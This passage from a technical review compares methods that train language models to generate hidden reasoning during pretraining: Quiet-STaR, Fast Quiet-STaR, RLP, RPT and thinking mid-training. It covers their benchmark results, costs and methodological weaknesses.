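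Some of the improvement could come from training on more mathematical text rather than from the thoughts. To check this, Zelikman and colleagues trained another copy of Mistral on the same text without thoughts, and they report that the model with thoughts predicted difficult tokens better. They also show five solutions from each model to one GSM8K problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses 7 of them, and she sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. The original Mistral and the copy trained without thoughts each reached $18 in one of their five solutions. The Quiet-STaR model reached it in four, though one of those wrongly stated that Janet sells all 16 eggs, and its fifth solution kept repeating the same line. This is only one problem, but it illustrates the shorter, more orderly solutions they describe.

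In another test, the model used hidden thoughts while writing out step-by-step solutions. Accuracy with a majority vote over eight solutions per problem rose from 40.6% to 47.7%, which suggests that hidden thoughts can help even when the model also reasons in writing. But the test had only 128 problems, so the gain is nine more correct answers (61 instead of 52), and much of it could be due to chance.

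### Where the gains are limited

Thoughts barely improve the prediction of an average token, because most tokens in ordinary text need little reasoning. After "the person is run-", for example, the next token is almost certainly "ing". Zelikman and colleagues found that thoughts left most predictions almost unchanged but substantially improved a small share of the difficult ones. In one example text, thoughts seemed most useful where the model had to recall something relevant, such as the name of a theorem, or begin the next step of a proof.

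This pattern makes sense, but part of it may be a statistical effect. If a token counts as difficult because the model without thoughts predicted it badly, almost any second prediction will tend to look better on it. The benchmark results do not have this problem, so they are stronger evidence that the thoughts help.

In several runs, benchmark accuracy rose and then fell as training continued. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the role of the thoughts can drift because the training does not target the benchmarks. Huang and colleagues also saw accuracy on GSM8K peak at around step 100 of a 150-step run and then decline. At 8 passages of 256 tokens per step, 100 steps is only about 0.2 million tokens. The method therefore works quickly, but there is no evidence here that it keeps improving with more data, which was much of the reason for using ordinary text.

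The original experiments also covered only one model, and they started from pretrained weights instead of training from scratch. The Qwen results extend the finding to a second model of about the same size, but with short, 8-token thoughts, Qwen's average over four benchmarks rose only from 48.7% to 49.3%. Generating a thought before every token also makes the model much slower, a problem that later methods try to solve.

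### Comparison with pause tokens

A thought gives the model extra computation as well as extra text, so its wording might not matter. Pause tokens are one way to examine this. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) add copies of one learned but meaningless token after a question and ignore the model's output until the last copy. This gives the model more computation before it answers, without writing a thought.

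Their main experiments used a model with 1 billion weights, fine-tuned separately for each task. When they added pauses only during fine-tuning, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 26.9% to 28.8%, less than the variation between runs, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 7.5% to 6.9%. Zelikman and colleagues consider this setup the closest comparison to Quiet-STaR, which also starts from a normally pretrained model, and they conclude that thoughts in language work better than pauses.

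The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. Mistral is about seven times larger, the scoring method is different, and Quiet-STaR involves no fine-tuning on the benchmarks. Zelikman and colleagues also cite the finding that more pauses reduced accuracy, but going from 10 to 50 pauses changed it only from 28.8% to 28.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 6.9% to 6.5% on GSM8K. When Goyal and colleagues also included pauses in pretraining, accuracy rose to 34.8% on CommonsenseQA and 8.5% on GSM8K, so a model can benefit from extra computation without meaningful text if it learns to use it early enough. A direct test would train Mistral on the same web pages with meaningless tokens in place of the thoughts.

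There is still a good theoretical reason to expect more from thoughts than from pause tokens. The model processes pause tokens in parallel, so they do not increase the number of steps it can carry out in sequence. It generates a thought one token at a time, and each token can build on the previous one. Goyal and colleagues explain that, for written reasoning in general, generating M tokens with an L-layer model allows roughly M × L sequential steps.

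### What the thoughts contain

Some of the published thoughts look like relevant reasoning. One occurs in a chemistry answer, just before the explanation of how magnesium nitride forms. The thought begins to restate the reaction between magnesium and nitrogen, and the text continues with "formed by heating the metal". Zelikman and colleagues interpret the thought as recalling that the process starts with magnesium, which makes "heating the metal" easier to predict. But the question had already given the equation, so the thought mainly repeats known information.

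Other useful thoughts are close to drafts of the next few words. One text explains that proving two sets equal takes two steps, and the thought begins partway through the description of the first, after "tends to". The thought continues "in some sense - to be the more difficult", while the actual text continues "trickiest for students". The reward encourages such thoughts because a near-copy of the coming text predicts it very well, even though it contains no intermediate reasoning.

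Some thoughts make little sense. While reading a CommonsenseQA question about repeatedly talking to the same person, the model began listing made-up answer options, starting with "a one-to-one correlation", and ran out of tokens partway through the second. Huang and colleagues show a similar failure on a GSM8K problem about the fibre needed for a robe. Just before the answer, where a thought should help most, the model with 8-token thoughts produced only "Q: The", as if starting a new question. They chose this example to show their own method's advantage, so it may not be typical.

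Zelikman and colleagues state that it is impossible to know whether the reasoning a model expresses in language accurately represents its internal processing, so even a sensible thought may not reflect how the model reached its prediction. The training does not require the thoughts to be understandable, but they are likely to be at least partly readable because they come from a model trained on human language. There are also no safeguards against harmful or biased reasoning that improves prediction. The researchers add that it is unclear how anyone should use the thoughts beyond improving language modelling.

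Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, point out that a model can bypass its written reasoning if it can still see the question when it answers. They trained models to answer from the reasoning alone and compared them with similar models that could also see the question. Corrupting the reasoning did more damage to the models that relied on it alone. The experiment did not include Quiet-STaR, but they list it among the methods that don't restrict the model to its reasoning. Quiet-STaR can bypass a thought in two ways, since the model can still use the earlier text and the mixing head can favour the prediction made without the thought.

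## After Quiet-STaR: cheaper thoughts and rewards from ordinary text

Quiet-STaR has to write a thought for each token it outputs. Huang and colleagues timed this with Mistral 7B. Given a 256-token prompt, the original model generated the next 128 tokens in 3.2 seconds. With 16-token thoughts, it took 52.7 seconds. Cutting the thoughts to 8 tokens reduced the time only to 33.0 seconds and lost about two-thirds of the gain in accuracy.

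### Shortening the thoughts, then removing them

Fast Quiet-STaR, by Huang and colleagues, starts with long thoughts and shortens them in stages. The model trains for 100 steps with 16-token thoughts, 50 with 12-token thoughts, and 50 with 8-token thoughts. In the last stage, it learns to predict the text without a thought, using the 8-token model's predictions as its standard.

The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and two more tests of everyday reasoning, PIQA and SIQA. The scoring is the same as in the original experiments.

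| Method | Time for 128 tokens (Mistral) | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.2 s | 32.0% | 48.7% |
| Quiet-STaR, 16-token thoughts | 52.7 s | 39.2% | 57.5% |
| Quiet-STaR, 8-token thoughts | 33.0 s | 34.5% | 49.3% |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, 12-token thoughts | 40.6 s | 43.1% | 55.1% |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, 8-token thoughts | 33.0 s | 41.7% | 53.5% |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, no thoughts | 3.2 s | 41.0% | 54.4% |

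With Mistral, the version without thoughts beat Quiet-STaR at every thought length and ran as fast as the original model. With Qwen, Quiet-STaR with the longest thoughts still scored best, 3.1 points above the version without thoughts.

Fast Quiet-STaR's 8-token model also had more training than the Quiet-STaR model it is compared with, 200 steps against 100. Extra steps alone probably don't explain the gain, because Quiet-STaR's accuracy on GSM8K fell when training went past about 100 steps. When Huang and colleagues reversed the stages, going from 8-token thoughts up to 16, the model did worse than Fast Quiet-STaR with 8-token thoughts. When they went straight from 16-token thoughts to none, Mistral's four scores averaged 35.8%, though this route also involved less training.

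The experiments don't include a copy of Mistral trained on the same web pages by ordinary next-token prediction. Such a copy would be the natural comparison, because the final model doesn't think at test time. The gain does carry over to a more usual test, in which the models wrote out solutions to GSM8K problems and the answer was chosen by a majority vote of six. Accuracy rose from 43.3% for the original Mistral to 52.4%.

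There is a problem with the printed formula for the last stage. The reward is

r = L(with thought) − L(without thought)

where L is −log p for the true next token, and the update changes the weights in the direction r ∇log p(true token). Suppose the thinking model gives the true token a probability of 0.4 and the model without thoughts gives it 0.1. Then r = 0.92 − 2.30 = −1.39, and the update makes the true token less likely, exactly where the model needs to catch up. With the opposite sign, the update would pull the two models' predictions together, which is the stated aim. The paper's appendix lists only training settings and does not settle the matter. Since accuracy rose, the sign is probably a misprint.

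Removing the thoughts also leaves a reader nothing to inspect. Any reasoning that remains takes place inside the network.

### RLP: long thoughts at a few positions

Having the model think less often during training can also reduce the compute needed. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA-led project, used thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens but rewarded them at only one randomly chosen token per document. A training step still took 2.25 times as long as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

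The reward for a thought is

r = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p₀(next token | text)

Here p₀ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model, which predicts without thinking. After each step, the copy's weights become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the current model's. If the copy gives the true token a probability of 0.1 and a thought raises this to 0.4, the reward is log 4, or about +1.39. If the thought lowers it to 0.025 instead, the reward is about −1.39.

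Quiet-STaR's reward, log p − log p̄, compares a thought with the average over the other thoughts at the same position and covers several future tokens. RLP's reward covers one token and compares thinking with not thinking. In theory, the second comparison fixes a weakness of Quiet-STaR, where the least harmful of several bad thoughts can get a positive reward.

However, this fix has no effect in the update as printed. RLP samples 16 thoughts at the chosen position, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward, and scales the result slightly. All 16 rewards include the same log p₀ term, so subtracting the average cancels it. In an example from Hatamizadeh and colleagues, four thoughts have rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. All four make the prediction worse, yet their weights in the update are −0.33, −0.07, +0.07 and +0.33. Adding 1 to every reward would leave these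 weights unchanged.

The RLP paper defends this by arguing that moving probability from worse thoughts to less bad ones still raises the expected reward. That is correct, but it means that RLP, like Quiet-STaR, learns by comparing thoughts with each other. If the code follows the printed algorithm, the copy is used only for measurement. This is consistent with a test of four update rates for the copy, in which the averages differed by only 0.7 points.

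During training, RLP makes the worse thoughts less likely, whereas Quiet-STaR does not train on them. RLP has no mixing head, so a prediction made after a thought depends only on that thought and the text. It also drops the ordinary next-token loss and updates the model only through the thought tokens.

### What RLP gained

The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small base model, on a billion tokens of general pretraining text. Its average over mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.3% to 36.0%. Ordinary continued training on the same tokens reached 30.9%. (The mathematics average divides five scores by six, which makes these figures about 2 points too low but hardly changes the gaps.)

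Most of that lead over ordinary training comes from the science tests. They count twice in the average, once with greedy decoding and once with random sampling. On GSM8K, RLP scored 74.5% and ordinary training 72.9%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, RLP raised accuracy from 50.1% to 56.1%, while ordinary training lowered it to 42.0%.

RLP generates far more text than it takes as input, so equal numbers of input tokens do not mean equal computation. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on Nemotron-CrossThink, a collection of questions and answers with explicit reasoning. RLP used 170 million tokens and raised the score from 34.2% to 43.4%. Ordinary training with the same computation used about 6 billion tokens and reached 38.0%. The comparison favours ordinary training, because it counts generating a token as the same amount of computation as training on one,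 although generation needs only about a third of the arithmetic.

This is good evidence that the method does more than use extra computation, although it comes from training on question-and-answer data, which Quiet-STaR was not meant to rely on. RLP did nearly as well with less tailored text, scoring 41.7% after training on academic papers and 41.6% after training on mathematics textbooks. It also predicted ordinary text better. On WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, the average −log p per token fell from 1.77 to 1.50, whereas Quiet-STaR's thoughts had barely helped with an average token.

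Some of the advantage remains after post-training, in which developers fine-tune a model on worked solutions and then apply reinforcement learning to questions with checkable answers. After identical post-training, the Qwen model trained with RLP averaged 42.5%, compared with 39.9% for the one given ordinary continued training. The gap halved, from 5.2 points to 2.6.

The initial gain was much larger with Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a 12-billion-weight model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP for 250 million tokens to a checkpoint from near the end of its pretraining. They compared the result with the finished base model, which had instead seen another 200 billion tokens of ordinary training. The average was 61.3% with RLP and 42.8% without it. But the RLP model was less accurate on AMC23, a set of American competition problems (57.2% versus 70.6%), and on MATH500, a sample of the MATH problems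 (78.7% versus 80.0%).

After post-training, RLP led on both of those tests, but its overall lead fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. With random sampling, the science average was higher without RLP, at 66.9% compared with 64.8%. Ordinary post-training therefore also provides much of the early gain. Part of that gain probably came from learning to work through a question and end with a usable answer. The base model scored 25.3% on GPQA, about the same as guessing among four options. An earlier checkpoint of the same model scored 11.6% on MMLU, well below guessing, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer.

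### Were Quiet-STaR's thoughts too short?

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with several limits on the length of a thought. The starting model averaged 34.0%.

| Limit on thought length | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 11.5% |
| 256 tokens | 14.1% |
| 512 tokens | 24.7% |
| 1,024 tokens | 38.9% |
| 2,048 tokens | 42.2% |
| 4,096 tokens | 42.2% |

Quiet-STaR's thoughts were 8 to 16 tokens long, far below the shortest limit here. They may have been much too short, and longer thoughts did score higher in Quiet-STaR's own results.

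Quiet-STaR improved on its starting model with 8 tokens, but the 64-token run did worse than no training at all, cutting GSM8K accuracy from 54.2% to 2.8%. Such a large drop suggests that training damaged the model's ability to write out a solution, perhaps by teaching it to stop early. Thoughts that were merely too short to help probably wouldn't have lowered accuracy this much.

Several differences between the setups could explain this. RLP's benchmarks let the model write a full solution, so a habit of stopping short lowers its scores. Quiet-STaR's main tests allowed no written solution, and its mixing head could fall back on the prediction made without a thought. Quiet-STaR also generates a thought before every token, but these thoughts cannot build on one another, so reasoning cannot continue past one thought unless the model writes part of it into the text.

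That last restriction is the best reason to think that Quiet-STaR's thoughts were too short for problems with several steps. The RLP figures don't show how much longer they should have been, because the models and training data also differ and *RLP* doesn't test Quiet-STaR. A fair experiment would train one model with one reward and vary only the length of the thoughts and the number of positions where they occur.

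The longer thoughts are not necessarily deeper. In a published example, a news story about a school ornament competition breaks off at "The four winning classes will". In its thought, the RLP-trained model predicts that the next sentence may describe what the classes will receive or how the ornaments will be displayed, and it adds a reminder to keep the neutral news tone. The thought is a sensible plan for continuing the story, but it contains no deduction.

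### Rewarding a correct guess

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (RPT; Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. The model reasons at length, then guesses the next token, earning 1 if the guess matches the text and 0 otherwise. Each token becomes a question with a known answer, which makes RPT closer to the original STaR loop than either Quiet-STaR or RLP. It also shares STaR's weakness that a lucky guess earns full reward regardless of the reasoning behind it.

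RPT also gives no reward for partial progress. A thought that raises the true token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 gets no reward if the model then states a different token. To avoid wasting effort on easy tokens, RPT uses a small model to select positions where the next token is uncertain, while RLP chooses positions at random.

Dong and colleagues applied RPT to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that had already learned to reason, using 4,428 competition problems with solutions. Before this training, the model predicted the next token correctly at the hardest positions 20.4% of the time without reasoning, but only 1.4% of the time when it reasoned first. RPT raised accuracy with reasoning to 23.8%. Most of that gain made up for the accuracy the model had lost by reasoning, and the net improvement over direct prediction was 3.4 points.

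RPT also improved accuracy on ordinary questions, from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. On a separate set of 200 reasoning problems, RPT scored 56.3% and the starting model 51.2%. Ordinary next-token training on the same solutions cut the score to 10.7%. This training evidently damaged the model's existing ability to reason, so it is a weak baseline. Reinforcement learning on the final answers to the same competition problems would have been a stronger one.

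Hatamizadeh and colleagues, who developed RLP, compared it with RPT on Qwen3-1.7B, a base model. With the same data and the same number of rewarded tokens, RLP averaged 42.9% and RPT 35.7%. They ran both methods themselves, and RPT's published results come from a model that could already reason, so the gap may not hold for stronger starting models.

### Thoughts from another model

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) use a stronger model for part of the work. Their "thinking mid-training" takes place between pretraining and post-training and has two stages.

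1. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b inserts thoughts into ordinary web text and mathematical pages wherever it judges them useful. The smaller model trains on the result by next-token prediction, and so learns both when to think and what to write.
2. On other passages, gpt-oss-120b marks only the places for thoughts. The smaller model writes a thought and continues the passage. gpt-oss-120b then compares this continuation with the original and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

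The judge can accept a continuation that differs in wording, so the reward does not depend on matching the exact next token. But the method is only partly self-taught, because a model that has already been post-trained supplies both the first thoughts and the rewards.

The table gives Llama-3-8B's average on four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA.

| Training before post-training | Before post-training | After post-training |
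|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Raw text | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Text with inserted thoughts | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| Inserted thoughts, then rewards | 33.9% | 38.4% |

The reward stage adds 11.7 points before post-training but only 3.6 afterwards. Most of the remaining advantage was already present after training on the inserted thoughts. The reward stage, which is the part most like Quiet-STaR, therefore contributes the least to the final result, at least for this model.

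Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, gained little overall. Training on the inserted thoughts lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 90.7% to 63.9%, and the reward stage brought it back to 89.1%. Its GPQA score rose from 38.8% to 42.5%. Llama had started at 1.2% on GSM8K, so it had far more to gain from learning to write out its reasoning. Like *RLP*, the paper does not compare its method directly with Quiet-STaR.

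Work on adding reasoning to pretraining text continued with *REER-PT* (August 2026), which uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, to guide the additions.

Tan and colleagues also train a model to judge its own answers, a task V-STaR gave to a separate verifier. On mathematics problems, a program checks each verdict against the known answer, and the model earns a reward for judging correctly. Adding this to mid-training and post-training raised an 8-billion-weight model's accuracy by an average of 4.7 points on four mathematics benchmarks. V-STaR's verifier lost its ability to write solutions as it learned to rank them, but this model improved at both writing and judging. Its verdicts also helped in choosing among eight solutions, although weighting a majority vote by them added only 0.7 to 2.6 points over a plain vote.
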